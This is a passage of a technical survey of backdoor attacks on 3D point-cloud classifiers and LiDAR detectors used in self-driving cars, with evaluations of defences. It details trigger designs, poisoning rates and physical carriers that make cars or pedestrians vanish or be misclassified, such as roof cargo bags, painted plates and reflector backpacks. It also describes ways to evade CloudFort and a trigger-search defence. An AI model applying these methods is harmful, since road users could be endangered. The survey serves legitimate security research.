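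Augmentation defends less well against a rotation that contains a small error. In *Be Careful with Rotation*, Fan, He and colleagues (2022) start from the identity matrix and add small numbers to some of its entries, mostly off the diagonal. The resulting matrix rotates the object slightly and shears it. They argue that such distortions look natural because calibration errors cause them in real scans. Random rotation during training lowered the ASR by only about five points, probably because rotating a sheared object does not undo the shear.

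The same trigger works on meshes, which describe a surface as connected triangles. Adding a loose ball to a mesh would break the closed surface that many mesh networks require. Pure rotations also fail. The network MeshCNN describes each edge by angles and length ratios, which rotation doesn't change. Ten random rotations gave an average ASR of 8.26% on MeshCNN, while the sheared version reached 100%.

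### IRBA: a different bend for every object

IRBA, a poison-only, dirty-label attack proposed in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, bends each object in a way that no single rotation or scaling can reproduce. It does this with weighted local transformation, a method other researchers had invented for data augmentation.

The attacker first picks 16 anchor points on the object, starting from a random point and then repeatedly taking the point furthest from those already chosen. This spreads the anchors over the whole shape. For each anchor a, the attacker makes a copy of the entire cloud, rotated by a small angle about all three axes and scaled, with the anchor as the fixed centre:

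T(x, a) = R · S · (x − a) + a

R is the rotation matrix and S the scaling matrix. The attacker then merges the 16 copies. The new position of a point x is a weighted average of its 16 copies, in which nearby anchors count for more:

x̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ · T(x, aⱼ), with wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2h²)

The weights add up to 1, and h sets how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. Since R and S are the same for every anchor, the result simplifies to

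x̂ = x + (R · S − I) · (x − ā)

where ā is the average of the anchors, using the weights for x. If ā were the same for every point, this would be an ordinary rotation and scaling. Because ā shifts from point to point, the object bends.

A one-dimensional example has anchors at 0 and 1, h set to 0.5, and scaling by a factor of 2 without rotation. The point at 0.5 stays where it is. The point at 0 moves outwards by 0.12, and the point at 0.2 moves outwards by 0.03, a quarter as far. A uniform stretch about the middle would have moved the point at 0.2 more than half as far as the point at 0. Neighbouring points have nearly the same weights, so the surface bends without tearing and leaves no outliers for a filter to delete.

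The attacker uses the same angle and scale for every poisoned object, but the anchors depend on the object's own shape, so each object bends differently. PCBA was designed not to move points for this reason. IRBA shows that networks can also learn a trigger that varies between objects. IRBA may need more poisoned data, though, since its main experiments altered 10% of the training data, compared with 0.17% for PCBA on ModelNet40.

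### How well the bend survives preprocessing

Without preprocessing, IRBA's ASR was 90.5% to 99.2% on the three data sets and four networks that Li and colleagues had used. With outlier removal and random rotation of up to 20 degrees added during training, ASR fell to 4% to 15% for the rotation trigger and 6% to 30% for the ball, but was still 73.3% to 98.8% for IRBA.

Heavier preprocessing weakens the attack. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the ASR was 96.6% after outlier removal and rotation about the vertical axis. Full turns about all three axes reduced it to 72.4%. Adding random scaling, shifts, dropped points and jitter (a small random movement of every point) reduced it to 47.5%, with clean accuracy at 90.7%, compared with 93.2% without any preprocessing. A trainer could thus halve the attack's success rate while losing 2.5 points of accuracy, but nearly half of the triggered objects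 would still get the attacker's label.

A defender who knows about IRBA can use weighted local transformation with random settings as augmentation. The ASR then ranged from 55.4% to 90.9%. The attacker used an angle of 5 degrees and a scale of 5. The ASR was 81% or more when the defender's random angles and scales went no higher than these values, and below 80% when they went up to 10 degrees and a scale of 10. Augmentation against the rotation trigger also worked much better when its range extended well past the attacker's angle.

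These figures all come from computer-designed objects. Ning and colleagues also tested both triggers on objects from KITTI's street scans, with 5% of the data poisoned and no preprocessing. Across six networks, the rotation's ASR ranged from 62.8% to 91.9% and IRBA's from 59.3% to 89.5%. Scanned objects already vary in pose and are often incomplete, so a small turn or bend may stand out less.

IRBA may also struggle when the model has to produce a shape rather than a label. *Information Blackhole* applied IRBA's bend to autoencoders, networks that compress a point cloud and then rebuild it. The attacker wants the network to rebuild a triggered object as a different shape. With 16 anchors, the output still looked like the original object. Using fewer anchors makes the bend stronger, and as the number fell to 12, the output moved towards the attacker's shape. The original geometry that survives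 in the input competes with the trigger, which is hardly a problem when attacking a classifier.

The bend is easier to notice when people can compare the altered object with the original. In the IRBA study, 20 participants saw clean and altered objects mixed together and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. IRBA scored between 1.4 and 2.4, and the ball scored 4.8 or 4.9. In a later study, participants could see the clean original, and IRBA scored 4.05.

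That later study proposed SPBA, an attack that changes only parts of the object. It divides the cloud into 32 patches of 32 neighbouring points and selects the 16 whose curvature varies most, because people notice changes there least. It then treats each patch as a small graph and expresses its points' positions as a sum of slow and fast variations across that graph. SPBA adds the same trigger to every patch in this form, then converts the result back to coordinates. It scored 1.53 with the human raters. Its ASR on ModelNet40 averaged 97.58%, and on PointNet++ it was still 95.01% after jitter, the most effective of the preprocessing steps tested individually. However, SPBA is a training-control attack that optimises the trigger and the victim's network together, an advantage IRBA's attacker lacks.

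### SRBA: leaving the geometry alone

Standard preprocessing changes coordinates, and so do all the triggers above. The attack of Ning and colleagues, SRBA, avoids coordinates altogether. Point clouds often contain more than positions. A laser scanner also records how strongly each point reflects its light, called the reflection intensity, and data sets made from computer models can include the surface normal, the direction in which the surface faces at each point. SRBA adds one fixed shift s to this extra feature:

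(p, f) → (p, clip(f + s))

Here p is the point's position, f is the feature, and clipping keeps the result within the normal range. The attacker applies the shift to a subset of points spread over the object and gives the object a false label. To choose s, the attacker briefly trains a surrogate model and searches for a small shift that the surrogate learns well. The search helps but is not essential, since most of 50 randomly chosen shifts also worked.

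With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was at least 94.4% on all six networks and all three data sets. Shifting only 100 points still gave an ASR of about 80%. When Ning and colleagues applied outlier removal and six kinds of augmentation together on KITTI, the ASR was 99.57%. A high ASR was to be expected, because none of the seven steps changes the feature.

Adding random noise to the feature is a fairer test. Adding it during training lowered the ASR to between 73% and 84% when the attacker had shifted 200 to 800 points per object. With the widest trigger, 1,024 shifted points, the ASR was 39.3% on ModelNet10 and 32.9% on KITTI. The noise therefore prevented more than half of the attacks with that trigger, although Ning and colleagues conclude that this defence is ineffective. A defender could also subtract each object's average intensity, which would cancel a shift that covers the whole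 object but only partly cancel one that covers some of the points.

SRBA threatens only models that take the extra feature as input, and Ning and colleagues gave it to all their victim networks. For a PointNet that takes only three coordinates per point, like the one described at the start, the poisoned samples would be ordinary objects with wrong labels and no trigger to learn. However, Ning and colleagues note that both classifiers and 3D object detectors use such features, and detectors for laser scans commonly take reflection intensity as a fourth input.

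### STONE: choosing the target by position

In most of these experiments, the attacker chooses one target class before training. In *STONE*, Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) plant several targets at once and choose between them when they use the trigger. The trigger is PointBA's small ball, and its position determines the class. For example, a ball in one corner of the unit cube might make the model predict "table", and the same ball in the opposite corner "girl".

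This works only if the network is sensitive to the ball's position. Shan and colleagues trained a PointNet with the ball at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and then moved it at test time. The ASR fell from nearly 100% at the original position to about 5% at a distance of 0.26. They also argue theoretically that the effect should fade exponentially with distance, but their argument approximates the network by a kernel that already fades this way, so the experiment is the better evidence.

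The attacker therefore spreads the balls out, using a greedy algorithm that always adds the position furthest from those already chosen. With four targets and 1% of the data poisoned in total (about 25 objects per target on ModelNet40), the ASR averaged 94.4% to 99.1%, depending on the data set and network. Marking each target with a pair of balls raised this to between 99.3% and 100%.

Shan and colleagues stopped at four targets, but the geometry would allow dozens if a spacing of 0.3 is enough. A regular grid in the cube would then have 64 positions, 56 of them on the outside, where they are less likely to collide with the object. However, each target needs its own poisoned samples, and the 0.26 comes from a single network and data set.

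The outlier-removal tests in *STONE* show that a ball trigger can work with only a few points. Each ball had about ten points. When the filter deleted the eight most isolated points of each object, the ASR stayed at 100% or just below, but when it deleted ten, enough to remove the whole ball, the ASR fell to about 20%. Pairs of balls survived both settings, but they have about 20 points, so deleting ten cannot remove them all.

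Rotation is a particular problem when a trigger's position determines the target. A 10-degree turn about the vertical centre line moves a ball in the corner by about 0.11, which is probably harmless. But a half turn swaps two of the four positions, (0.05, 0.95, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05, 0.5), so a trainer who used random rotations through the full circle would mix up the two targets.

### What the triggers alter, and what could carry them

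The table compares the ASR before and after preprocessing. The third column gives results from the SPBA study for the single step that lowered ASR the most, using PointNet++ on ModelNet40. The fourth gives results from Ning and colleagues for outlier removal and six augmentations applied together, using PointNet on KITTI. This combination also lowered clean accuracy by about six or seven points.

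| Trigger | What it alters | Worst single step | All seven steps | Possible physical carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (PointBA) | A few per cent of the points | Outlier removal: 98.87% to 46.47% | 99.91% to 4.47% | A real ball |
| Rotation (PointBA) | All points, rigidly | Rotation about the vertical axis: 96.68% to 7.66% | 62.76% to 1.52% | The object's own pose |
| Bend (IRBA) | All points, unevenly | Jitter: 98.26% to 90.03% | 74.26% to 21.56% | A 3D-printed copy |
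| Curved patches (SPBA) | About 44% of the points | Jitter: 97.97% to 95.01% | Not tested | None known |
| Feature shift (SRBA) | Intensity or surface normals, no coordinates | Not tested | 98.68% to 99.57% | A reflective coating, for intensity only |

The triggers that resist preprocessing best are also the hardest to build. A ball is easy to make, and Li and colleagues found that with false labels its size and position can vary without much loss of ASR. STONE needs each ball at a fixed place in the box around the object, which might mean mounting it on a pole. A rotation needs no equipment. Li and colleagues imagine a car, tilted slightly upwards, that the network classifies as a plant. But any car standing at that angle would also activate the backdoor, so tests on ordinary street data might reveal it. A system that aligns every object before classifying it also removes the trigger rotation,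 unless the attacker can edit the data after alignment.

The IRBA study suggests that an attacker could 3D-print a bent object or fool the scanner with a laser, but its experiments are all digital. Printing might work for a chair but not for a pedestrian. The SPBA study describes its trigger as purely digital. For SRBA, a coating that reflects more laser light could raise the intensity, though the attacker would have to get the increase roughly right at different distances and angles. Surface normals follow from the shape, so a real object could not carry the version of the trigger that alters them unless its geometry also changed.

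## Road scenes from LiDAR: backdoors in 3D object detectors

The classifiers in the previous sections receive one object at a time, already cut out of its surroundings, but a self-driving car has to find the objects first. Its laser scanner, or LiDAR, records around 100,000 points from the road, the buildings and the traffic. A 3D object detector turns these points into a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. PCBA's street experiments used objects cropped from KITTI and so skipped detection.

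### More ways to be wrong

An attacker who poisons a classifier changes one label per sample, but a detector's training scan comes with a list of boxes, and the attacker can delete, resize, move or reclassify each one. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) lists four goals of BadDet, a 2022 attack on detectors for photographs: inventing an object, changing the class of one object, changing the class of all of them, and making objects vanish. Attacks on LiDAR detectors have mostly tried to make a car vanish or to shrink its box.

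The trigger also has to work from any side, at longer distances, where it returns fewer points, and when other vehicles hide part of it. Many detectors sort the points into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) and keep only a limited number from each, so a small trigger can lose points before the network processes them.

### A cargo bag on the roof

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector. The attacker contributes scans to a company's training data, knows the architecture of its detector, and wants the vehicle behind a car to fail to detect it. The trigger is a bulky object on the car's roof. The attacker adds the object's points to some training scans, simulating the laser's rays to make the pattern realistic, and deletes the bounding-box labels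 of the cars underneath. The attacker uses a surrogate model to help choose the spot on the roof where the object most changes the features the model computes for the car.

With 14% of the training scans poisoned, the PIXOR detector missed 92% of the KITTI cars that carried the trigger, a ball of 0.4 m radius at an optimised spot on the roof. The miss rate fell to 74% when the spot was random, and to 71% when the spot was optimised but the ball was half as wide.

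Zhang and colleagues then strapped a 1.1 m long cargo bag to the roof of a Honda and drove a car with a scanner towards it, from 30 m away to 5 m. The backdoored detector missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans. It missed it in 95% of 256 scans when the Honda was moving, and in 76% of 191 scans when a suitcase replaced the bag. They don't report how often a clean detector misses the Honda with the same bag on its roof, so it is unknown how many of these misses the bag alone would cause.

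Because a car without a box is easy to spot in training data, a second version of the attack leaves every real car and its box unchanged. It adds clusters of points that the surrogate detects as cars but that don't look like cars to a person, puts the trigger on them, and gives them no box. When 50 people marked the vehicles in such scans, they picked out the fake ones only 13.5% of the time. This version reached an ASR of 75% in KITTI and 94% with the cargo bag on the road.

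They tested a defence that added scans of correctly labelled cars with various objects on their roofs to the training data, one for each poisoned scan. The ASR fell from 94% to 77% with a mixture of balls, cylinders and boxes, and to 72% with boxes alone, the shape closest to the bag. Adding more scans might have lowered it further.

### A painted sign on the rear window

A cargo bag is conspicuous. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, replaced it with a metal plate of 8 by 12 inches on the rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. So small a plate returns few points, and the attack relies on their brightness. The plate has a coat of titanium dioxide paint, which scatters laser light widely instead of reflecting it like a mirror. Since the attacker cannot know the angle at which the beam will arrive, the digital version of the trigger uses a standard model of rough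 surfaces, averaged over the angles:

R ≈ (ρ/π) · (A + 4B/(3π))

R is the simulated reflectance, ρ is the paint's diffuse reflectance, and A and B depend on the paint's roughness. The simulation also gives the plate fewer points as it gets farther away, down to a fixed minimum. Doubling the distance halves the number of points along each side, so the total falls to a quarter.

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's training scans, using shrunken boxes as the false labels. They tested the detectors on their own recordings of a car with the real plate. The attack success rate, based on how the predicted boxes shrank, was 90.2% to 94.0% on three LiDAR detectors. The 2022 attack scored only 34% to 43% in the same test, but there its trigger was the small plate instead of a cargo bag.

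Painting the plate mattered more than modelling its reflectance. On a fourth detector, the painted plate had an ASR of 95.9%, compared with 78.4% for a copper plate and 37.3% for an aluminium one. Giving the digital trigger random brightness values instead of calculated ones lowered the ASR only to 91.8%. The rates of 95.9% and 91.8% correspond to 47 and 45 successes out of 49, so the benefit of the reflectance model may be only two test cases.

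### Mirage: correct labels and a car-like cluster

Parsons and Li propose Mirage, in which the attacker changes no labels but tries to make the detector report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car. They describe it as the first clean-label attack on standard LiDAR detectors by an attacker who cannot see the model. An earlier clean-label attack, BadMDA (2025), needs inside access to a network of vehicles that share what they perceive. The fake-vehicle version of the 2022 attack also left every real object correctly labelled, although Parsons and Li class that work as dirty-label.

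In their threat model, the attacker adds a few altered scans to the training data without changing the labels, the training process or the detector. They also describe an even weaker attacker, who only leaves an object beside parked cars where a data-collection vehicle will pass. In the experiments, they edit scans after they are recorded, which corresponds to the stronger attacker.

To tie the trigger to the class "car" without a false label, the attacker builds a cluster of points that already looks like a car to a detector. The surrogate, a network called 3DSSD, processes points directly, so the attacker can compute how moving each point would change its output. Parsons and Li trained it on nuScenes, another public driving data set, and then on KITTI cars, with "car" as its only class. They started with 250 random points inside a sphere of 1 m radius and moved them to solve

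minimise over δ: the average of L_cls + L_loc + L_den on x ∪ δ

where x is a scan containing a car and δ is the set of trigger points. L_cls rewards a confident "car" prediction at the trigger, L_loc pulls the predicted box towards the trigger's centre, and L_den rewards having several candidate boxes nearby. Nothing in the formula asks for the shape of a car.

The attacker adds the cluster to one car in each of 16 training scans, 0.5% of the 3,260. The attacker inserts four slightly shifted copies of each point, 1,000 points in total, so that enough of them survive the sorting into pillars. The cars keep their correct labels, so the detector should learn to treat the cluster as a sign of a car. At test time, the attacker adds the cluster to a pedestrian or a cyclist.

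### How much of the effect is a backdoor?

Parsons and Li mainly attacked PointPillars, which sorts points into pillars, but also tested SECOND, which uses voxels. They compared the optimised cluster with a random sphere of the same size and number of points, which they also planted in training. The table gives the share of 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists that the detector replaced with a car, and the share that were missing from its output altogether.

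| Detector and object | Random sphere: car | Random sphere: vanished | Mirage: car | Mirage: vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, pedestrian | 29% | 71% | 63% | 37% |
| PointPillars, cyclist | 55% | 45% | 83% | 15% |
| SECOND, pedestrian | 47% | 38% | 45% | 34% |
| SECOND, cyclist | 66% | 17% | 50% | 20% |

On PointPillars, Mirage made the detector label an average of 73% of the objects as cars, compared with 42% for the random sphere. A predicted car counted if it was within 3 m of the trigger and had a confidence of at least 0.1, which is a lenient threshold. For SECOND, Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the scans, used a larger trigger and accepted cars within 5 m. The random sphere still did better, averaging 56.5% to Mirage's 47.5%, but most of the sphere's detections had low confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, its average fell to 8.0%, while Mirage's fell to 25.5%.

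PointPillars stopped detecting almost all triggered objects as pedestrians or cyclists, even when the trigger was the random sphere. This may have little to do with poisoning, since a thousand extra points around a pedestrian could hide the person from any detector. The predicted cars may not depend on poisoning either, because the cluster was designed to look like a car to an unpoisoned surrogate and might also fool a clean PointPillars as an adversarial example. Testing the same triggered scans on a clean detector would settle this, but Parsons and Li report no such test. Success rose with the poisoning rate, which suggests that training contributes something. The gain was modest, though, as the best result in their 360 combinations of settings was 83%, with at least ten times as many poisoned scans.

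It is also unclear how much the poisoning reduces performance on clean scans. Mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds objects without reporting ones that aren't there, fell by 6.1 points, to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra round of training, because the random-sphere detector lost even more (7.7 points). But that detector was also trained on poisoned data, so isolating the poison's effect would require a detector retrained on clean scans.

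### From the file to the street

Parsons and Li propose, but have not built, a trigger made of chrome spheres on thin black struts. A pedestrian could wear it as a backpack, or a cyclist could fix it to the rear rack. The device they illustrate, which they label a disappearance trigger, is 0.4 m across and has 30 reflectors. In their tests of different trigger sizes, the detector misclassified few objects as cars until the trigger's radius reached 1 m, and a backpack 2 m across would be hard to wear.

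The digital trigger also differs from what a scanner would record of a real object. It has 1,000 points at any distance, whereas a real object loses about three quarters of its points when the distance doubles. In the poisoned scans it sits at the centre of the car, where the bodywork would block most of the laser light. The cargo bag and the painted plate are better evidence of a physical threat, because both worked on recordings of real objects.

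### Defences against Mirage

Parsons and Li did not test any defences, but they argue that existing ones are poorly suited to 3D object detectors. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need one set of features per training sample, while a scan contains many objects and the trigger occupies a small part of it. CloudFort, a defence for point-cloud classifiers, combines several predictions about a single object. Neural Cleanse is designed for a bounded input and a small trigger for each class. Outlier removal could delete the trigger points, but it might also delete the few points that come from a distant pedestrian.

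A defender could partly avoid this problem by cropping each car with its labelled box and screening the crops. The poisoned cars would still make up at most 0.5% of their class. At 0.5%, the guarantee for spectral signatures requires the poisoned and clean groups to be about three times as far apart as at 5%. The method can work even when the guarantee doesn't hold, so an experiment is needed to find out whether it would detect these cars.

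A defender could also search the training scans for compact, very bright clusters next to cars. Parsons and Li doubt this would work, because reflective traffic signs produce similar clusters throughout KITTI. Searching only inside the cars' boxes would exclude most signs, but not number plates, which are also reflective.

### Cameras and repeated scans

Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a camera might detect the car their trigger hides. Whether the camera helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that project each laser point onto the camera image and attach the image features found there. Pixels with no laser point on them have little influence, so most of a trigger in the image is lost, and the part that remains varies each time. On two of the three detectors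 they tested, ordinary image triggers had an ASR below 50%. The third, EPNet, uses the image more continuously, and two of the three ordinary triggers exceeded 90% on it.

BadFusion avoids the problem with a patch 15 pixels wide, placed where the laser points are densest. The patch is a single colour, so any pixels that survive look the same. In digital tests with 15% of the training data poisoned, the ASR for shrinking boxes was between 90.5% and 95.3% on the three detectors, although the attacker altered only the images. The painted plate reached its 95.9% on a fusion detector whose training images the attacker had left unaltered. A camera that feeds the same poisoned network is therefore weak protection. None of these studies tested a vehicle with a separate camera detector that could overrule the LiDAR.

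The success rates are also measured on single scans, while a vehicle takes several per second and can use what it detected in earlier ones. In the cargo-bag test, a miss rate of 96% means that the detector found the Honda in seven or eight of the 187 scans. Software that tracks objects from scan to scan might have kept track of the car if those detections were spread over the approach, but if they all came at the end, it might have been too late to brake. Zhang and colleagues did not run tracking software. Parsons and Li argue that a worn trigger would stay with its victim from one scan to the next, but they did not measure the effect over a sequence either.

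### A model without classes

Detectors assign a class to every box, but the autoencoders in *Information Blackhole* rebuild shapes and output no class. The study therefore measures the attack's success by the average distance between the rebuilt shape and the attacker's target shape, and also reports the usual reconstruction error on clean objects. Parts of the original shape can remain in the output, which the study attributes to the compressed codes, where triggered chairs and triggered tables still form separate groups. Its remedy, which requires control of training, pushes the codes of triggered objects towards a single bell-shaped distribution to merge these groups. With IRBA's bending trigger on ShapeNetPart, this reduced the distance to the target shape from 0.0221 to 0.0138, while the error on clean objects rose from 0.0059 to 0.0065. With PointBA's ball trigger, the output was already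 close to the target, and the distance fell only from 0.0016 to 0.0014. The study did not test whether the backdoor affects other models that reuse the poisoned encoder.

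## Defending point-cloud classifiers

A company that trains its own point-cloud classifier can clean the training data first, but one that buys a finished model has to inspect the model or check each point cloud before classifying it.

### Cleaning the training data

Most trainers use preprocessing as their first defence. Outlier removal deletes many ball triggers and random rotation disables rotation triggers, but neither stops IRBA, which bends the point cloud, or SRBA, which shifts features. In late 2025, Shan and colleagues still considered outlier removal one of the most effective defences available before training.

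Activation clustering and spectral signatures analyze a network's activations, so they can run on point clouds without changes, but the few published results are poor. Ning and colleagues computed spectral-signature scores for 3,000 clean objects and 500 objects with SRBA's trigger from each of two data sets. The scores of the clean and triggered objects overlapped too much for the method to separate them.

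*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, by the group behind PCBA, also rates spectral signatures and activation clustering as ineffective against PCBA. It cites the group's attack paper for this, but the preprint of that paper tests only outlier removal. If these defenses do fail, the rarity of poisoned samples alone would not explain it. An average class in the trainer's share of ModelNet40 has about 220 objects, so PCBA's 15 poisoned objects would make up about 6% of the class, slightly more than the 5% in the CIFAR-10 attack that Tran and colleagues used.

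FLARE, a newer screening method, combines unusual activations from all the hidden layers, splits the samples into two clusters and flags the more stable one as poisoned. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, which introduced SPBA, tested FLARE on DGCNN networks trained on ModelNet40 at a 10% poisoning rate. FLARE detected 62.0% of the poisoned samples when the trigger was a rotation, 56.9% when it was an added ball, 48.0% for IRBA and 29.8% for SPBA.

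Deleting these samples would probably not remove the backdoors. With 57% of the ball samples gone, about 4% of the training data would still be poisoned, and STONE planted backdoors for four targets at once by poisoning 1%. For SPBA, about 7% would still be poisoned, and the attack reached an ASR of 96.27% on PointNet++ with 2.5%. SPBA's attacker also controls the training, so the victim might never get to screen the data.

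### Searching for a point instead of a patch

Neural Cleanse searches for a pixel mask, but point clouds have no pixels, so a defense from the PCBA group searches for a position in space instead. The defender has the trained classifier and ten clean objects per class, but has no training data and cannot train a network. For each class, the defender looks for a position near the objects where adding one point changes the classifier's prediction for most of them. One point is enough because the shape of the cluster that PCBA inserts hardly matters.

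Searching every pair of source and target classes would take 1,560 searches for 40 classes, and many would fail because no single point near the object leads to the chosen target. The defender therefore runs one search per source class s and accepts any change of label. The search minimises

Σ [ h(s | X ∪ {c}) − max over k ≠ s of h(k | X ∪ {c}) ] + λ · Σ d(c, X)

Here c is the position of the extra point, h is the classifier's raw score for a class, and d(c, X) is the point's distance from the object X, as in PCBA's placement search. Both sums run over the ten objects, and the first sum falls as another class's score overtakes that of s. The algorithm adjusts λ as PCBA's search does, but it uses the suspect network instead of a surrogate and requires at least 90% of the objects to change class. The class that most of the objects change to becomes the suspected target.

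If the average distance r_s from this position to the source objects is short, that is a warning sign, like a small patch in Neural Cleanse. However, clean classifiers also have such positions, usually between similar classes. The researchers call these intrinsic backdoors and use two more measurements to tell them from planted ones:

- r_t is the average distance from the position to objects of the suspected target class. It tends to be short for an intrinsic backdoor.
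- w measures agreement between objects. The defender repeats the search for each object separately and compares the direction of each result with that of the shared position. A planted trigger sits in one place, so the directions should agree, whereas an intrinsic backdoor can have a different position for each object. The scores are rescaled so that w runs from 0 to 1 across the classes.

The alarm depends on a combination of all three:

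r = w · r_t / r_s

The defender takes the class with the largest r and asks how unusual that value is. A backdoor planted for chairs may also work on other classes, so the defender sets aside every class with the same suspected target and fits a gamma distribution G to the rest. If K is the number of classes and J the number set aside, the p-value is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K−J)

This is the chance that the largest of K − J ordinary values would exceed r_max. A p-value below 0.05 raises the alarm.

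The researchers tested nine classifiers with PCBA backdoors and nine clean ones, all trained on ModelNet40. The method detected eight of the nine backdoors, identified the correct target each time, and raised no false alarms. It narrowly missed the sofa-to-monitor attack, with a p-value of 0.054. The lowest p-value for a clean classifier was 0.093, so the method also avoided a false alarm by only a small margin. With the distance r_s alone, it would have detected seven backdoors and raised four false alarms.

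Each of these backdoors had a single source class. PointBA's ball works on every class, so nearly all the classes might point to the same target, leaving almost no values for fitting the distribution. The two-class KITTI task would have the same problem. A rotation, a bend or a feature shift has no position to find. Nobody seems to have tried it, but an attacker who knows the method could also put the cluster where objects of the target class already have points. This would make r_t small, so the planted backdoor would look intrinsic.

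### Repairing the model

After an alarm, the defender still needs a working classifier. Fine-tuning or pruning might repair an image classifier. *CloudFort* says that fine-tuning and other image defences are poorly suited to point clouds. To support this, it only cites the papers on PCBA, PointBA and IRBA, and it reports no test of its own. Ning and colleagues and the SPBA researchers did not test fine-tuning or pruning either, so it is unclear how well these repairs work on point clouds.

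Fine-pruning may work better against some triggers than others. If only a ball in an empty corner can activate a certain PointNet feature, that feature should stay low on clean objects, and the defender would prune it early. The points of a rotated or bent object lie in more ordinary places, so this kind of trigger is more likely to share features with clean objects.

### CloudFort: leaving out one region at a time

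CloudFort leaves the backdoored model in use and is meant to correct its predictions without any clean data. Three planes through the centre divide the space around an object into eight regions. The classifier labels eight versions of the object, each with the points in one region removed. CloudFort repeats this with the planes turned by 45 degrees about each of the three axes, which gives four groups of eight predictions.

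Suppose a PCBA cluster makes the model classify chairs as toilets, and the cluster lies in region 3 of 8. Leaving out any other region keeps the cluster, so the model answers "toilet". Leaving out region 3 removes the cluster, so the model answers "chair", as long as the rest of the chair is recognisable. A majority vote would therefore return the attacker's label by seven to one.

CloudFort therefore looks for the minority label. It treats the object as triggered if three of the four groups contain more than one label and there are at most three different labels overall, or if all four groups are mixed and there are at most four different labels. A greater variety of labels suggests that the cuts removed important parts of a clean object. CloudFort gives a triggered object the label whose total count is closest to four, since the true label should appear about once per group. For any other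 object, it keeps the classifier's prediction for the whole cloud.

A rotation trigger can defeat this rule. Cutting any region out of a rotated chair leaves the rest of it rotated, so the trigger may still work in all 32 versions. The table shows the ideal outcome for each kind of input.

| Input | Labels in each group of eight | Mixed groups | Total count | CloudFort's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
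| Clean chair | 8 chair | 0 | 32 chair | Chair |
| Chair with a cluster in one region | 7 toilet, 1 chair | 4 | 28 toilet, 4 chair | Chair |
| Rotated chair | 8 toilet | 0 | 32 toilet | Toilet |

Removing part of a rotated chair does not undo the rotation, though it might still disturb the network enough to change some predictions. IRBA's bend and SRBA's feature shift also spread over the whole object. The experiments in *CloudFort* cover only PCBA.

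The CloudFort experiments used eight class pairs from ModelNet40 and three networks. In seven of the pairs, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0% and 14%, and CloudFort restored the correct class for 75% to 100% of the triggered objects. Clean accuracy was between 78.9% and 84.8%. Xiang and colleagues measured 88.5% to 91.5% for the same three networks without a backdoor or a defence, so CloudFort may lower clean accuracy by roughly 6 to 12 points. Some of the loss probably occurs because CloudFort treats some clean objects as triggered and picks a minority label, which is likely to be wrong. A version with only the first group of eight had a similar ASR but mostly lower clean accuracy, as low as 72.1%.

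CloudFort failed on the eighth pair, car to plant, where the ASR was 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two classes in the network's features. With flower pot or bathtub as the target, the ASR on PointNet was only 6% and 18%, respectively, and neither class overlapped with cars in a plot of the features. The plot for car and plant is thin evidence of similarity, since it showed only one car among the plants.

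The position of the cluster could also explain the failure. The plane x = 0 is a boundary in both the first group and the group whose planes are rotated about the x-axis. If the cluster is centred on this plane, each cut in those two groups removes at most about half of it, and the remaining half should be enough, since five points gave PCBA an ASR above 80%. All eight predictions in each of these groups would then be "toilet". At most two groups would have mixed predictions, so CloudFort would keep the attacker's label. The planes y = 0 and z = 0 have the same weakness. An attacker could exploit it by placing the cluster level with the object's centre, but the CloudFort experiments include no adaptive attack.

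PointGuard, a 2021 defence against adversarial examples, classifies random samples of the points and takes a majority vote. If the samples are small enough, most will contain no trigger points. The method has a proof of robustness, but *CloudFort* describes its loss of accuracy on normal inputs as unacceptable for many uses. The SPBA paper also mentions cross-modal restoration, which rebuilds an object using a second kind of data. This could in principle undo a bend in the object as well as remove an added ball, but the paper does not test it.

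### Disturbing the input

A defender can apply STRIP to point clouds by overlaying the points of clean objects on the suspect object. Ning and colleagues found that this distinguished objects with PointBA's ball from clean ones, because the ball still activates the backdoor after the merge. It failed against SRBA because merging disrupts the trigger, so the predictions varied as much as they did for clean objects. Similarly, heatmaps of the points that most influence the prediction highlighted PointBA's ball but showed only scattered points for SRBA.

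Ning and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the reflection intensity or surface normals at test time. Over 100 runs, both attack success rate and clean accuracy fluctuated widely, and the noise helped only when it roughly cancelled the attacker's shift.

*PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test designed for point clouds. The defender applies several corruptions based on the ModelNet40-C benchmark, such as jitter or rotation, to the object. The defender raises the severity of each corruption step by step and records the first level at which the label changes. The list of these levels is the object's corruption robustness score.

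In PointCloud-C, a similar benchmark, the standard deviation of jitter rises from 0.01 at the first severity level to 0.05 at the fifth, and the largest rotation angle rises from 6 to 30 degrees (*Benchmark Details*). A clean chair might change its label at the third level of jitter, while a chair with a ball is still classified as a "toilet" at all five. A second, nonlinear classifier then learns to recognise unusual scores. *CloudFort* notes that the defender needs clean samples for comparison.

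*PointCRT* reports an average AUC above 0.934 in its abstract. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a triggered object as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The abstract also states that test-time detectors from image classification are ineffective on point clouds. That claim is too broad if it includes STRIP, which detected the ball trigger well in Ning and colleagues' test.

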